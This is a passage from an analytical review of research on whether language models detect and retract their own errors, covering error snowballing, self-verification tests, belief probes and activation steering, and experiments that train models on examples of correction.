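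Models also copied errors they would probably not have made themselves. For the multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues picked the planted wrong answer at random. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, about a third of a model's wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. Across seven small open models, the share that matched ranged from 45% to 87% after two copies of the error in the assistant's turns, and from 75% to 99% after ten.

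The models also copied correct answers. Nam and colleagues planted correct programs that a person had rewritten in an unusual way. One solved a puzzle about rearranging three letters by listing every possible arrangement with its answer. When the assistant's turns contained five copies of the planted program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used that program's approach in all 50 attempts at three of the five problems, though it had never done so before. GPT-4.1 did so on only one problem.

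These results fit imitation of the context better than a preference for the model's own answers. If every earlier reply in a conversation gives the answer C, the most likely next reply is also C. Exposure bias doesn't fully explain the results, because it predicts more errors but not repetition of the same error.

Nam and colleagues also conclude that being good at a problem offers little protection, which is true of GPT-4.1 but less so of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1's accuracy on each mathematics problem with the assistant's errors was barely correlated with its accuracy without them (0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those models mostly still solved the problems they found easy.

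### Do larger models snowball faster?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied errors that models made themselves. Models wrote long factual answers, and Claude searched the web to label each claim as supported or unsupported. For four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti compared the rate of unsupported claims after a supported claim with the rate after an unsupported one. The main comparison used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to reduce the influence of topics a model knew nothing about.

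| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti concludes from the rising ratio that mistakes compound more in larger models. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two error rates stays at about 20 percentage points. The ratio rises because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which makes the same difference proportionally larger.

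The comparison also doesn't show that one error caused the next. Neighbouring claims are often about the same thing, and a model that lacks information about where a minor politician studied probably also lacks information about when they graduated. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong doesn't solve this problem, because neighbouring claims within the remaining answers can still be related in this way.

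The paper's headline claim that larger models are less reliable also rests on how much the rate of unsupported claims rises from the beginning of an answer to the end. Chakrabarti reports this as a percentage of the starting rate. On LongFact++, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, the figures convert as follows:

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
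|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The rate of unsupported claims rose much more in relative terms for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-4B, but less in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B ended its answers with about the same rate as Qwen3-4B had at the beginning. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims at both the beginning and the end of an answer. They still got worse over the course of an answer, which is an important result but a weaker one than the headline claim.

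As with Wu and colleagues' translations, the text could get worse towards the end even if early errors didn't cause later ones. A writer usually puts the best-known facts first, and a model that does the same will run out of facts it knows. Larger models know more, but they would still run out eventually.

### A doubt that lasts less than a token

Chakrabarti also measured the models' next-token entropy around the first unsupported claim in an answer. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is almost certain. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.57 just before the claim, jumped to 1.39 at the claim's first token, and settled at 0.63. In all four models tested, the jump halved in less than one token, while their disagreement with the larger Qwen3-14B took about three tokens to halve.

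Entropy here measures uncertainty about the next token, not about whether the claim is true. The second half of a surname is usually easy to predict from the first, even if it is the wrong surname. The drop in entropy fits the idea that a model becomes more certain of a guess once it has begun to state it, but entropy would drop in much the same way after the first token of many true claims.

A different measure, semantic entropy, is how much a model's answers disagree about a claim when it answers the same prompt many times. In a run of unsupported claims, it was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that models cannot monitor these errors. Entropy could also be lower because the other answers never mention the later details. If none of them supports or contradicts a claim, they all fall into the same category and the measured disagreement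 is zero.

To test whether the disagreement with a larger model causes further errors, Chakrabarti altered the smaller model's token probabilities as it generated each answer. When the larger model gave a high probability to a token that the smaller one rated too low, a program reduced the spread of disagreement across the possible tokens while keeping the average the same. In Qwen3-8B this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer from 34.6% to 12.8%. The reduction ranged from 35% to 74% across six models, although Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Trying to widen the spread did not help in four of the six, so the benefit did not come just from disturbing the model. But the method uses the larger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge.

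In a narrower test, Chakrabarti made the change only between one unsupported claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This result is much less convincing because the test used only places where the second claim had been unsupported in the original run, so anything that changed the model's wording would have prevented some of those errors. In Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers, half of the claims after an unsupported one were supported, whereas the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of the second errors.

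### No room for a retraction

None of these experiments measured retraction. Sinha and colleagues let the model reply only with a number, and Serval only with a single line in a fixed format, so a model that detected a mistake had no way to say so. Nam and colleagues scored only the answer, so a silent change of mind counted the same as an admission of error. Chakrabarti labelled claims one by one, so an invented fact would still count as unsupported even if the model took it back in the next sentence. The experiments show that errors in the context can lead to more errors, particularly repeats of the same one, but a model could be prone to such errors and still retract them when given the chance.

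It is also uncertain how much a retraction would help, because the error stays in the context. Serval's last experiment gives some indication. He put irrelevant text before every record, waited for the model's first numbering error, and then inserted one reminder of the correct number. He did this in 15 runs. The numbering recovered and stayed right in four, recovered but went wrong again in five, and never recovered in five. The remaining run ended too soon to tell. When he put a reminder before every record from the second onwards, the model made no numbering errors in any of 20 runs.

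The irrelevant text was still there after the single reminder, so the later mistakes may have been new ones rather than a return to the old number. The reminder also came from outside the model, and a model might respond differently to a correction it wrote itself. To test this directly, researchers could let models comment on their earlier totals, then compare the models' accuracy after errors they retracted with their accuracy after errors they left alone.

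## Whether models recognise their own errors

A model may fail to retract a false statement because it does not recognise that the statement is false. Researchers have tested this by asking models to judge answers and by examining their activations as they write. The two methods can give different results for the same error, since a model may reject an answer when asked about it even though its activations showed no sign of doubt while it was writing that answer.

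### Early tests

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, without outside feedback on whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they stopped the review as soon as the model's answer was right, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

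How far accuracy fell depended on the wording of the message. Llama 2 70B dropped from 62% to 43.5% on the word problems when told to report any serious problems with its answer, but only to 58% when asked to verify the answer and explain. A request to look for problems implies that there are some, and the latitude experiments with Gemma showed how strongly such a hint can affect a model. The drop therefore reflects suggestibility as well as poor error detection.

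Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of its sorted list. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly said there was none, in 53% of cases.

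To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once it was located, Tyen and colleagues deleted the wrong step, had the model write a different one and let it finish. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when they picked the step at random. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The method also removed the mistake from the context, whereas a model that retracts an error has to recover with the mistake still there.

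Puzzles like these are unlike most real uses of a model. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts label 900 responses to more realistic tasks, then measured what share of the faulty responses each model flagged. When GPT-4 judged its own responses, it flagged 48% of the faulty ones for writing mathematics problems, 12% for deciding whether a question had an answer and 7% for checking claims against evidence. The experts flagged between 82% and 96%.

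GPT-4's precision on the same tasks was between 80% and 100%. Among the 12 models tested, stronger ones tended to have higher precision and lower recall on GPT-4's responses. A model with this pattern may call an answer wrong only when the evidence is strong, so low recall doesn't prove that it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. It found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

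### What current models can detect

Models have since become much better at finding errors in other people's work. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's 350 problems. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The summary gives no rate of false alarms and doesn't separate the AI's contribution from that of the people using it. Still, the experts who wrote the problems had missed these errors. In 2023, by comparison, GPT-4 often failed to find a mistake in a sorted list of words.

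Locating an error in a long record is still hard. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored automatic methods ranging from simple rules to language models acting as judges. The best method was tested on the complete records of 126 failed runs by AI agents on multi-step tasks. In 45% of the runs, it picked the step that people had marked as the decisive mistake, compared with 12% for a random choice. That is below GPT-4's 53% in 2023, but these tasks are far harder, and people can disagree about which of several mistakes was decisive.

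A model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the mistake in someone else's solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's work even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on altered reasoning about images. Missing steps were harder to detect than contradictions or invented details, both for all six models and for people.

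None of these tests used the models' own errors, which seem to be harder for them to recognise. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For example, a judge that accepted half of another model's errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

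A model can miss its own errors without being biased towards its own answers. If it gives a wrong answer because it has learned a false fact, it will rely on the same false fact when it checks. Adjusting for which model judges the answer and which model made the error doesn't remove this problem, because it arises only when they are the same model.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own short answers to general knowledge questions and asked whether each was correct. It confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. It distinguished right from wrong better when the researchers had chosen the wrong answers, even plausible ones. But Gemma's own answers were produced by greedy decoding, so each was the answer it rated most likely. Such an answer would be hard for Gemma to reject whoever had written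 it.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it was given a second attempt, whereas Huang and colleagues' models had become less accurate. Gemma rarely judged a correct answer to be wrong, so reviewing its answers put few correct ones at risk.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations at the line break directly after the answer. Among wrong answers, the probe separated those that Gemma would flag from those it would accept with an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probabilities that Gemma had given to the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.48. The line break came before the instruction to check the answer, so Gemma had already begun to evaluate the answer without being asked.

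In that test, Gemma read a finished answer in a new prompt. To retract an error, a model has to make the same judgement while it is still writing.

### Answers that contradict what the model knows

Yang and Jia studied retraction using errors that a model should be able to recognise. Suppose a model answers "Name a politician who was born in New York City" with Hillary Clinton. In separate conversations, the researchers ask it where Clinton was born and what her profession is. If it replies that she was born in Chicago, it has contradicted its answer. The researchers then let it continue from "Hillary Clinton" to see whether it retracts. A second set of requests has the form "Name a child of Joe Jackson".

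None of the three small models retracted more than 26% of such answers, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on the first set. Between 77% and 99% of the models' retractions were justified. A much larger version, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers. The wording of the request changed the retraction rate even more than model size did. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% when the request began "Can you name" and 6% when it ended "Just name one".

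Some of the retractions are also doubtful. An automated judge counted any response that pointed out a conflict with the request as a retraction. One example of a retraction in its instructions is a response about a football manager who was supposed to come from Sydney. The response says that he was born in Melbourne and adds "near Sydney, Australia", which excuses the answer more than it withdraws it.

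Yang and Jia considered two explanations for the low retraction rates. A model might internally classify its answer as wrong but not retract it, or it might classify the answer as right at that moment, despite its output in a separate conversation. To test these explanations, they trained probes on 2,400 question-and-answer pairs from other datasets, half of them with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They use the model's "belief" to mean the probe's classification of the answer, based on the model's activations just after it answers.

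These probes were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. They were much better at predicting which answers the models would retract, even though the training data contained no retractions. The models tended to retract answers that the probes classified as false and keep those classified as true. Three measures of the models' uncertainty, including how often a model repeated its answer when asked again, were barely better than guessing (AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53). Yang and Jia conclude that the models believed their wrong answers while giving them.

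Another of their results complicates this conclusion. They trained a separate probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it identified the right ones with 82% accuracy, so the activations did contain information about which answers were wrong. Some of this information may be incidental, because the researchers took some of the right answers from a list instead of from the model, and those could differ in other ways. But if the information is real, Llama stores it in a form that has little influence on whether it retracts.

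### Changing the belief

A probe can only show that belief and retraction go together. To find out whether one causes the other, Yang and Jia used steering, which means changing a model's activations directly and observing what it does. A model processes each token in a series of layers. For each layer l, they averaged the activations after right answers and after wrong answers in the other datasets, and took the difference:

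vₗ = (average after right answers) − (average after wrong answers)

Adding a multiple of vₗ at the last token of a new answer moves the model towards belief, and subtracting it moves the model towards disbelief. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the first set of requests, and for two attempts to improve its judgement. The figures for right answers are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

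| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 3% |
| Steered towards disbelief | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards belief | 1% | 0% |
| Steered according to the second probe | 74% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |

In all three models, steering towards disbelief led to retraction in over 70% of cases, and steering towards belief brought the retraction rate close to zero. But steering every answer in the same direction made Llama retract almost everything or almost nothing, whether or not the answers were right. Retraction became selective only when the second probe set the direction for each answer.

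Steering worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing. Llama stopped right after the answer 74% of the time without steering, 99% when steered towards belief and 0.2% when steered towards disbelief. Unsteered, it continued after about 311 of the 1,202 answers and retracted about 172. More than half of the continuations were retractions, unless some retractions came after a full stop, which Yang and Jia count as stopping. Llama's stopping was therefore partly a sign that it had accepted the answer, and not just a habit of giving short replies.

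Steering still changed how often the model retracted when the researchers added "is" after its answer to keep it from stopping there. On the first set, adding "is" without steering had raised Llama's retraction rate to 57%. With "is" added, Llama retracted 97% of its wrong answers when steered towards disbelief and 32% when steered towards belief. So belief affects what the model writes after its answer as well as whether it continues.

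Yang and Jia traced this effect to attention, which determines how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token and what content it takes from that token. They copied either the weights or the content from a steered run into an ordinary run with "is" added. Copying the weights raised retraction on the first set only from 57% to 59%, while copying the content raised it to 98%. Steering had mainly changed how the model represented the answer. A model may build on an error because later tokens draw on a representation that marks the error as true.

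A smaller test suggests that the effect extends to mathematics. Yang and Jia took 188 word problems that Llama had got wrong and steered it around the first mistaken token. In one problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, which then has to begin again. Llama had calculated the time for only the remaining 60%. When steered towards disbelief, it wrote the same phrase, but then added that the download had to start from the beginning and reached the right answer. Steering towards disbelief corrected 38% of the 188 answers, while steering towards belief corrected 18%, so nearly half of the improvement may come from disturbing the calculation in any way.

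### Fine-tuning on verdicts

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 85% on new requests from the first set, and from 15% to 90% on the second set. But on the first set it also rejected about a quarter of its right answers, up from 3%.

This training seems to have done more than teach Llama a phrase. It seems to have made the model's belief more accurate and left the link between belief and retraction in place. The original probes, which the researchers had not retrained, distinguished Llama's right answers from its wrong ones better than before. The old steering directions also still worked, and steering towards belief reduced the fine-tuned model's retractions on the first set to 28%.

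*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar improvement in mathematics. Small models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at judging them and better at recovering from errors inserted into half-finished reasoning.

These results make ignorance an unlikely explanation for the original failures, because training on a few thousand short verdicts could hardly have taught Llama the birthplaces of people in the new requests. But the training made the model give a verdict after every answer, which is easier than interrupting an ordinary response to say that something in it is wrong.

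### The direction that separates the model's turn from the user's

Belief is not the only thing that affects whether a model corrects an error. Tsui looked for an internal counterpart to the difference between errors in the model's own response and identical errors in a user's message. For each planted error, he recorded the activations at its last token in both positions, then averaged the differences over all N errors:

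d = (1/N) Σ (h in the model's response − h in the user's message)

Here h is the activations in one layer, and d is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onwards, the directions he computed from different sets of questions were far more similar than chance would explain, so d reflects something more general than the content of particular problems.

He then subtracted multiples of d from the activations in layer 13 while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B processed errors in their own responses. This moves the activations towards what they would be if a user had written the error. As he increased the multiple from 1 to 3, the models corrected more errors, even on question sets he had not used to compute d. A random direction of the same size generally had little effect, and reversing d generally had no effect or made corrections rarer.

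A multiple of 5 was too strong in some cases. At that strength, Llama's accuracy on the simplest questions fell from 49% to 27%, and the model sometimes printed the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if replying to someone else's message.

This shows that an error's position can affect correction through the model's internal state, but not that the model recognises the text as its own, because d may partly encode that a reply to the user is due. It would be useful to know whether d overlaps with Yang and Jia's belief direction, since changing either can make a model reconsider an answer it would otherwise have kept.

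"Wait" seems to work differently from steering along d. Tsui's steering used multiples of 1 to 3. On the same scale, adding "Wait" moved the activations along d by an average of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, yet both models corrected many more errors after the word. He suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words come before a re-evaluation. Base models' ability to recover after "Wait" fits this explanation. The measurement covers only one layer in two small models, and it is stronger evidence against a large shift along d at that layer than for any particular alternative.

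### Restarting after an artificial push

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that models can break off in the middle of a response when researchers push them off topic, which is surprising if models accept their errors while writing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one subject or kind of text. While a model answered a question such as how to calculate a probability, they strengthened an unrelated feature at every token.

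McKenzie and colleagues strengthened a feature for body positions in Llama 3.3 70B, which led the model to begin one response by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability instead. The explanation still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, because the feature remained strengthened throughout. The researchers call such recoveries endogenous steering resistance.

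Explicit restarts are rare. With steering, Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%. The scoring counted only explicit restarts, so it left out cases where a model drifted back to the question without comment.

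McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether a response matched its question. Switching these off cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features of similar strength caused no reduction. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happened with them switched off. About half of the features were more active when the text was off topic and the other half when it was on topic, and some seemed to respond more to the structure of a text than to its subject.

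A further test suggests that the model can restart without detecting the steering itself. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B the opening of an off-topic response, presented as its own. Reading this text was enough to trigger a restart in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's, so continued steering made recovery harder.

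Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. When the researchers gave a steered model an on-topic passage to continue, its average relevance score rose from 8.7 to 30.4. After a restart that the model had written itself, the score for a passage of the same length was 54.5. The restart therefore did more than add relevant text to the context, perhaps because of the wording of the correction or the internal processes that produced it.

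Training a model to restart more often does not necessarily make its restarts better. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the response stayed about the same.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can reject an answer when asked about it, accept the same answer while writing it, and yet sometimes interrupt itself when it has gone off topic. These results are compatible if a model can have a fact without using it at a particular moment. A request for a politician born in New York leads from a city to a person. To check the answer "Hillary Clinton", the model has to go from the person to her birthplace, Chicago, and nothing in the request makes it do so. If it doesn't retrieve the birthplace, it has no reason to classify the answer as false. When asked separately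 "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it retrieves the birthplace directly.

Going off topic is easier to detect because the question and the answer are both in the context. A model that has written about sitting and standing can compare those words with the question about probability without recalling anything else. The same reasoning may explain why "is" helped on the first set. A sentence that begins "Hillary Clinton is" often continues with a description, which may include her birthplace. A description of Joe Jackson's supposed child is less likely to mention the parents. Yang and Jia did not test this explanation, but they could by making models state the birthplace or the parents before continuing.

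Their results support difficulty in detecting errors as a cause, although the difficulty is not simple ignorance, because the model has the fact but does not apply it while answering. The results count against the idea that these models recognise their errors at that moment and keep quiet because training has rewarded confidence. Rewards could still have contributed by making the models more inclined to accept their own answers. Llama's second probe also leaves open the possibility that the model carries some information about the error but does not act on it.

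Pressure toward self-consistency is also still a possible explanation. Yang and Jia measured the model's belief only after it had answered, so giving the answer may have raised the measured belief, as Ortega and colleagues' account of self-delusion would predict. Measuring belief when the same name appears in a user's message instead would help to test this.

Difficulty in detecting errors cannot explain every failure to retract them. The models Tsui tested corrected planted errors in a user's message but left the same errors uncorrected in their own responses, and most of those errors were easy to detect once a model looked for them. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in at most 13.5% of cases, even after text plainly about the wrong subject. If it noticed the problem more often than that, it lacked the habit of saying so, as the explanation from edited text predicts.

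The evidence on belief also comes only from models that answer at once, because Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models. This cause of failure may be less common in reasoning models, since working at length gives them a chance to write down the fact that contradicts their answer. In Tsui's tests, when Qwen3-14B's own response contained an error, it still reached the right answer in 12% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 84% with it on.

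## Training experiments that add examples of correction

If models seldom retract errors because their training text seldom shows anyone doing so, adding examples of retraction should make them retract more often. Experiments that change the training text are therefore the most direct test of the edited-text explanation. Researchers have run them on small models trained from scratch, where they control all the training text, and on finished assistants, where they can only add to the text the developers used.

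### A synthetic test with false starts

Ye and colleagues needed to know where every error was, so they used a program to write both the problems and the solutions. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another and asks for one of them. In one example, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, answers are remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The hard part is ordering the steps so that each quantity is computed before it is used. GPT-4o could not solve such problems when they required more than ten operations.

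Each sentence of a solution names a quantity and then computes it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before the model can compute it, and the model cannot erase the name afterward.

The program made retry data, in which a correction immediately follows a wrong step, by inserting false starts into correct solutions. For example, one solution begins to define the number of school daypacks in each film studio before working out the quantities it depends on. It then prints a special token that means "go back" and defines the messenger backpacks instead. The retry rate r is the chance of a false start at the beginning of each sentence. After each false start, another can follow with the same probability, so the average number per sentence is r/(1 − r), or 0.25 at a rate of 20% and 1 at a rate of 50%.

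The researchers trained models on medium problems with up to 15 operations or hard ones with up to 21, then also tested them on longer problems. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Since false starts use up tokens, the retry data included fewer problems, which put the models trained on it at a disadvantage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longest problems when the description comes before the question, and the average over all the tests.

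| Retry rate in training | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| 5% | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
| 40% | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |

Average accuracy rose with every increase in the retry rate. On medium problems with 23 operations, the share of wrong answers fell from 22.3% without retry data to 6.4% at the highest rate.

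At a retry rate of 20%, training on such data hardly taught the models to make mistakes. They made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem, although 12 sentences of their training text contained about three. A correct step was still the most likely way to begin a sentence, so a model that picks likely tokens will usually begin with one. At a rate of 50%, however, the models made two to four false starts per problem. Masking the wrong steps, which leaves them in the text but does not train the model to predict them, made almost no difference to accuracy (97.7% on average at the highest rate, compared with 97.5% without masking).

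A false start in this experiment is a much milder error than GPT-4's claim that 9791 is not prime. The model names a quantity and goes back before computing anything, so it has not stated anything false, let alone defended it. The closest parallel is o1 breaking off mid-sentence to work out the degree of a polynomial.

### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

In models trained only on correct solutions, Ye and colleagues' probe detected about 60% of mistaken steps. Over all quantities, it identified with 99% accuracy whether one was ready to compute. The models' activations therefore often contained the information needed for a correction, even though their training included no examples of correction.

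The researchers then used the probe to correct solutions as the model wrote them. Whenever the probe flagged a sentence, a program deleted it and had the model write a new one, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for the best model trained on retry data. A perfect detector would have raised accuracy much further, so much of the shortfall comes from the probe's missed errors and false alarms.

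The 60% figure also suggests that retry data did more than teach models to report mistakes they already detected. If a model had corrected 60% of its wrong answers on those problems and left the rest unchanged, the share of wrong answers would have fallen from 22.3% to about 9%, but it fell to 6.4%. Retry data may have improved detection, or it may have improved the first attempts. Blocking the "go back" token during the test would show how much of the gain depends on going back.

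The quality of the corrections mattered too. Real errors are hard to collect for ordinary mathematics, so Ye and colleagues tried an easier substitute, inserting a quantity from later in the solution as a false start. At a retry rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5%, nearly as good as the best results with real errors. At 50% it fell to 74.6%, far below the model trained without any errors. Some of the "mistakes" were steps that the model could have taken at that point, so at high rates the data probably taught it to abandon correct steps. Adding more corrections can therefore lower accuracy, which matters for reasoning models' traces, where most reconsidering leaves the answer unchanged.

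### Adding the corrections later

Developers would find it much cheaper to add retry data at the end of training than to pretrain a model again. Ye and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on error-free solutions and then fine-tuning them on retry data. In most runs they used LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The size of those matrices sets how much the model can change. These are the results for a retry rate of 20%:

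| Training | Medium, 23 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 77.7 | 91.8 |
| Then LoRA, smallest matrices | 63.3 | 85.2 |
| Then LoRA, largest matrices | 78.8 | 91.8 |
| Then LoRA, best average of any setting | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 88.3 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 91.6 | 96.2 |

LoRA brought little or no improvement, and with small matrices it made results worse. Training lasted about as long as pretraining, so a lack of data doesn't explain this. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining and was no better than training on retry data from the start with the same total number of tokens.

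Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put corrections in the pretraining text. Their results support a slightly different claim, that the model has to change a lot before it can correct its errors. Full fine-tuning taught the model to do this even after error-free pretraining, so pretraining is not the only stage at which it can learn.

The same pattern appeared in a protein model studied by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*. The model reads measurements from a mass spectrometer and writes out the amino acids of a short protein, one token each. Such models have tokens for the 20 amino acids but none for marking a mistake, so the researchers added one called "reflect". In the training sequences, they inserted a random amino acid at a random position, followed by the new token and the correct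 amino acid. The model learned to correct itself from pretraining on these sequences, but not from fine-tuning alone. Inserting more errors helped up to a point.

They attribute part of the improvement to less overfitting, because sequences that vary from one pass to the next are harder to memorise. Ye and colleagues' models may have benefited from this too, even though the researchers kept the number of tokens equal. A gain in accuracy after training on corrections is therefore weaker evidence about retraction than a count of successful retractions would be.

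### A few thousand examples for a finished assistant

Tsui's experiment seems to contradict all of this. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, and its self-correction blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer before and after fine-tuning, with the same errors planted in each position.

| | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
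|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message, before | 79.7% | 65.2% | 18.1% |
| Error in the user's message, after | 67.8% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
| Error in the model's response, before | 13.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Error in the model's response, after | 61.9% | 36.3% | 23.2% |

Some of the reduction comes from how the blind spot is defined. It compares how well a model corrects errors in its own responses with how well it corrects users' errors, so it also shrinks if the model gets worse at correcting users, as Llama did on two of the three sets. If Llama had kept its original accuracy on users' errors, its blind spot would have fallen to 22% on SCLI5 and 44% on GSM8K-SC, instead of the 9% and 35% that Tsui reports. Llama still became far better at correcting errors in its own responses.

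Tsui capped the training examples at 1,024 tokens, which removed most of the mathematical ones. Over 98% of the remaining examples came from other subjects, yet the model improved on arithmetic and competition problems. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from this data, so it probably learned a general habit of reviewing what it had written.

Tsui also fine-tuned a model on the same data with the error corrections removed. He concludes that the corrections account for much of the reduction. Even without them, the solutions to multiple-choice questions ruled out wrong options one by one, which resembles trying something and correcting it. The model therefore still learned something like correction from this data, and the comparison may understate how much corrections matter. The reduction may also come partly from other things the model learned, such as continuing to write after stating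 an answer, where Llama had often stopped.

### From a remedy to a cause

Tsui calls the fine-tuning result causal evidence that the blind spot comes from the training data. *ReCoT* similarly argues that small models that handle both images and text tend to repeat earlier assumptions because their fine-tuning data is mostly positive. It proposes training in self-correction to fix this.

But fine-tuning on corrections could reduce the failure even if a lack of such examples didn't cause it. Appending the word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%, more than the fine-tuning did, but that doesn't show that the blind spot arose because too few users type "Wait". Changing activations along the conversational-role direction also made Llama correct more errors. If human graders had taught Llama to avoid visible corrections, training it on several thousand examples of them would probably weaken that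 lesson too.

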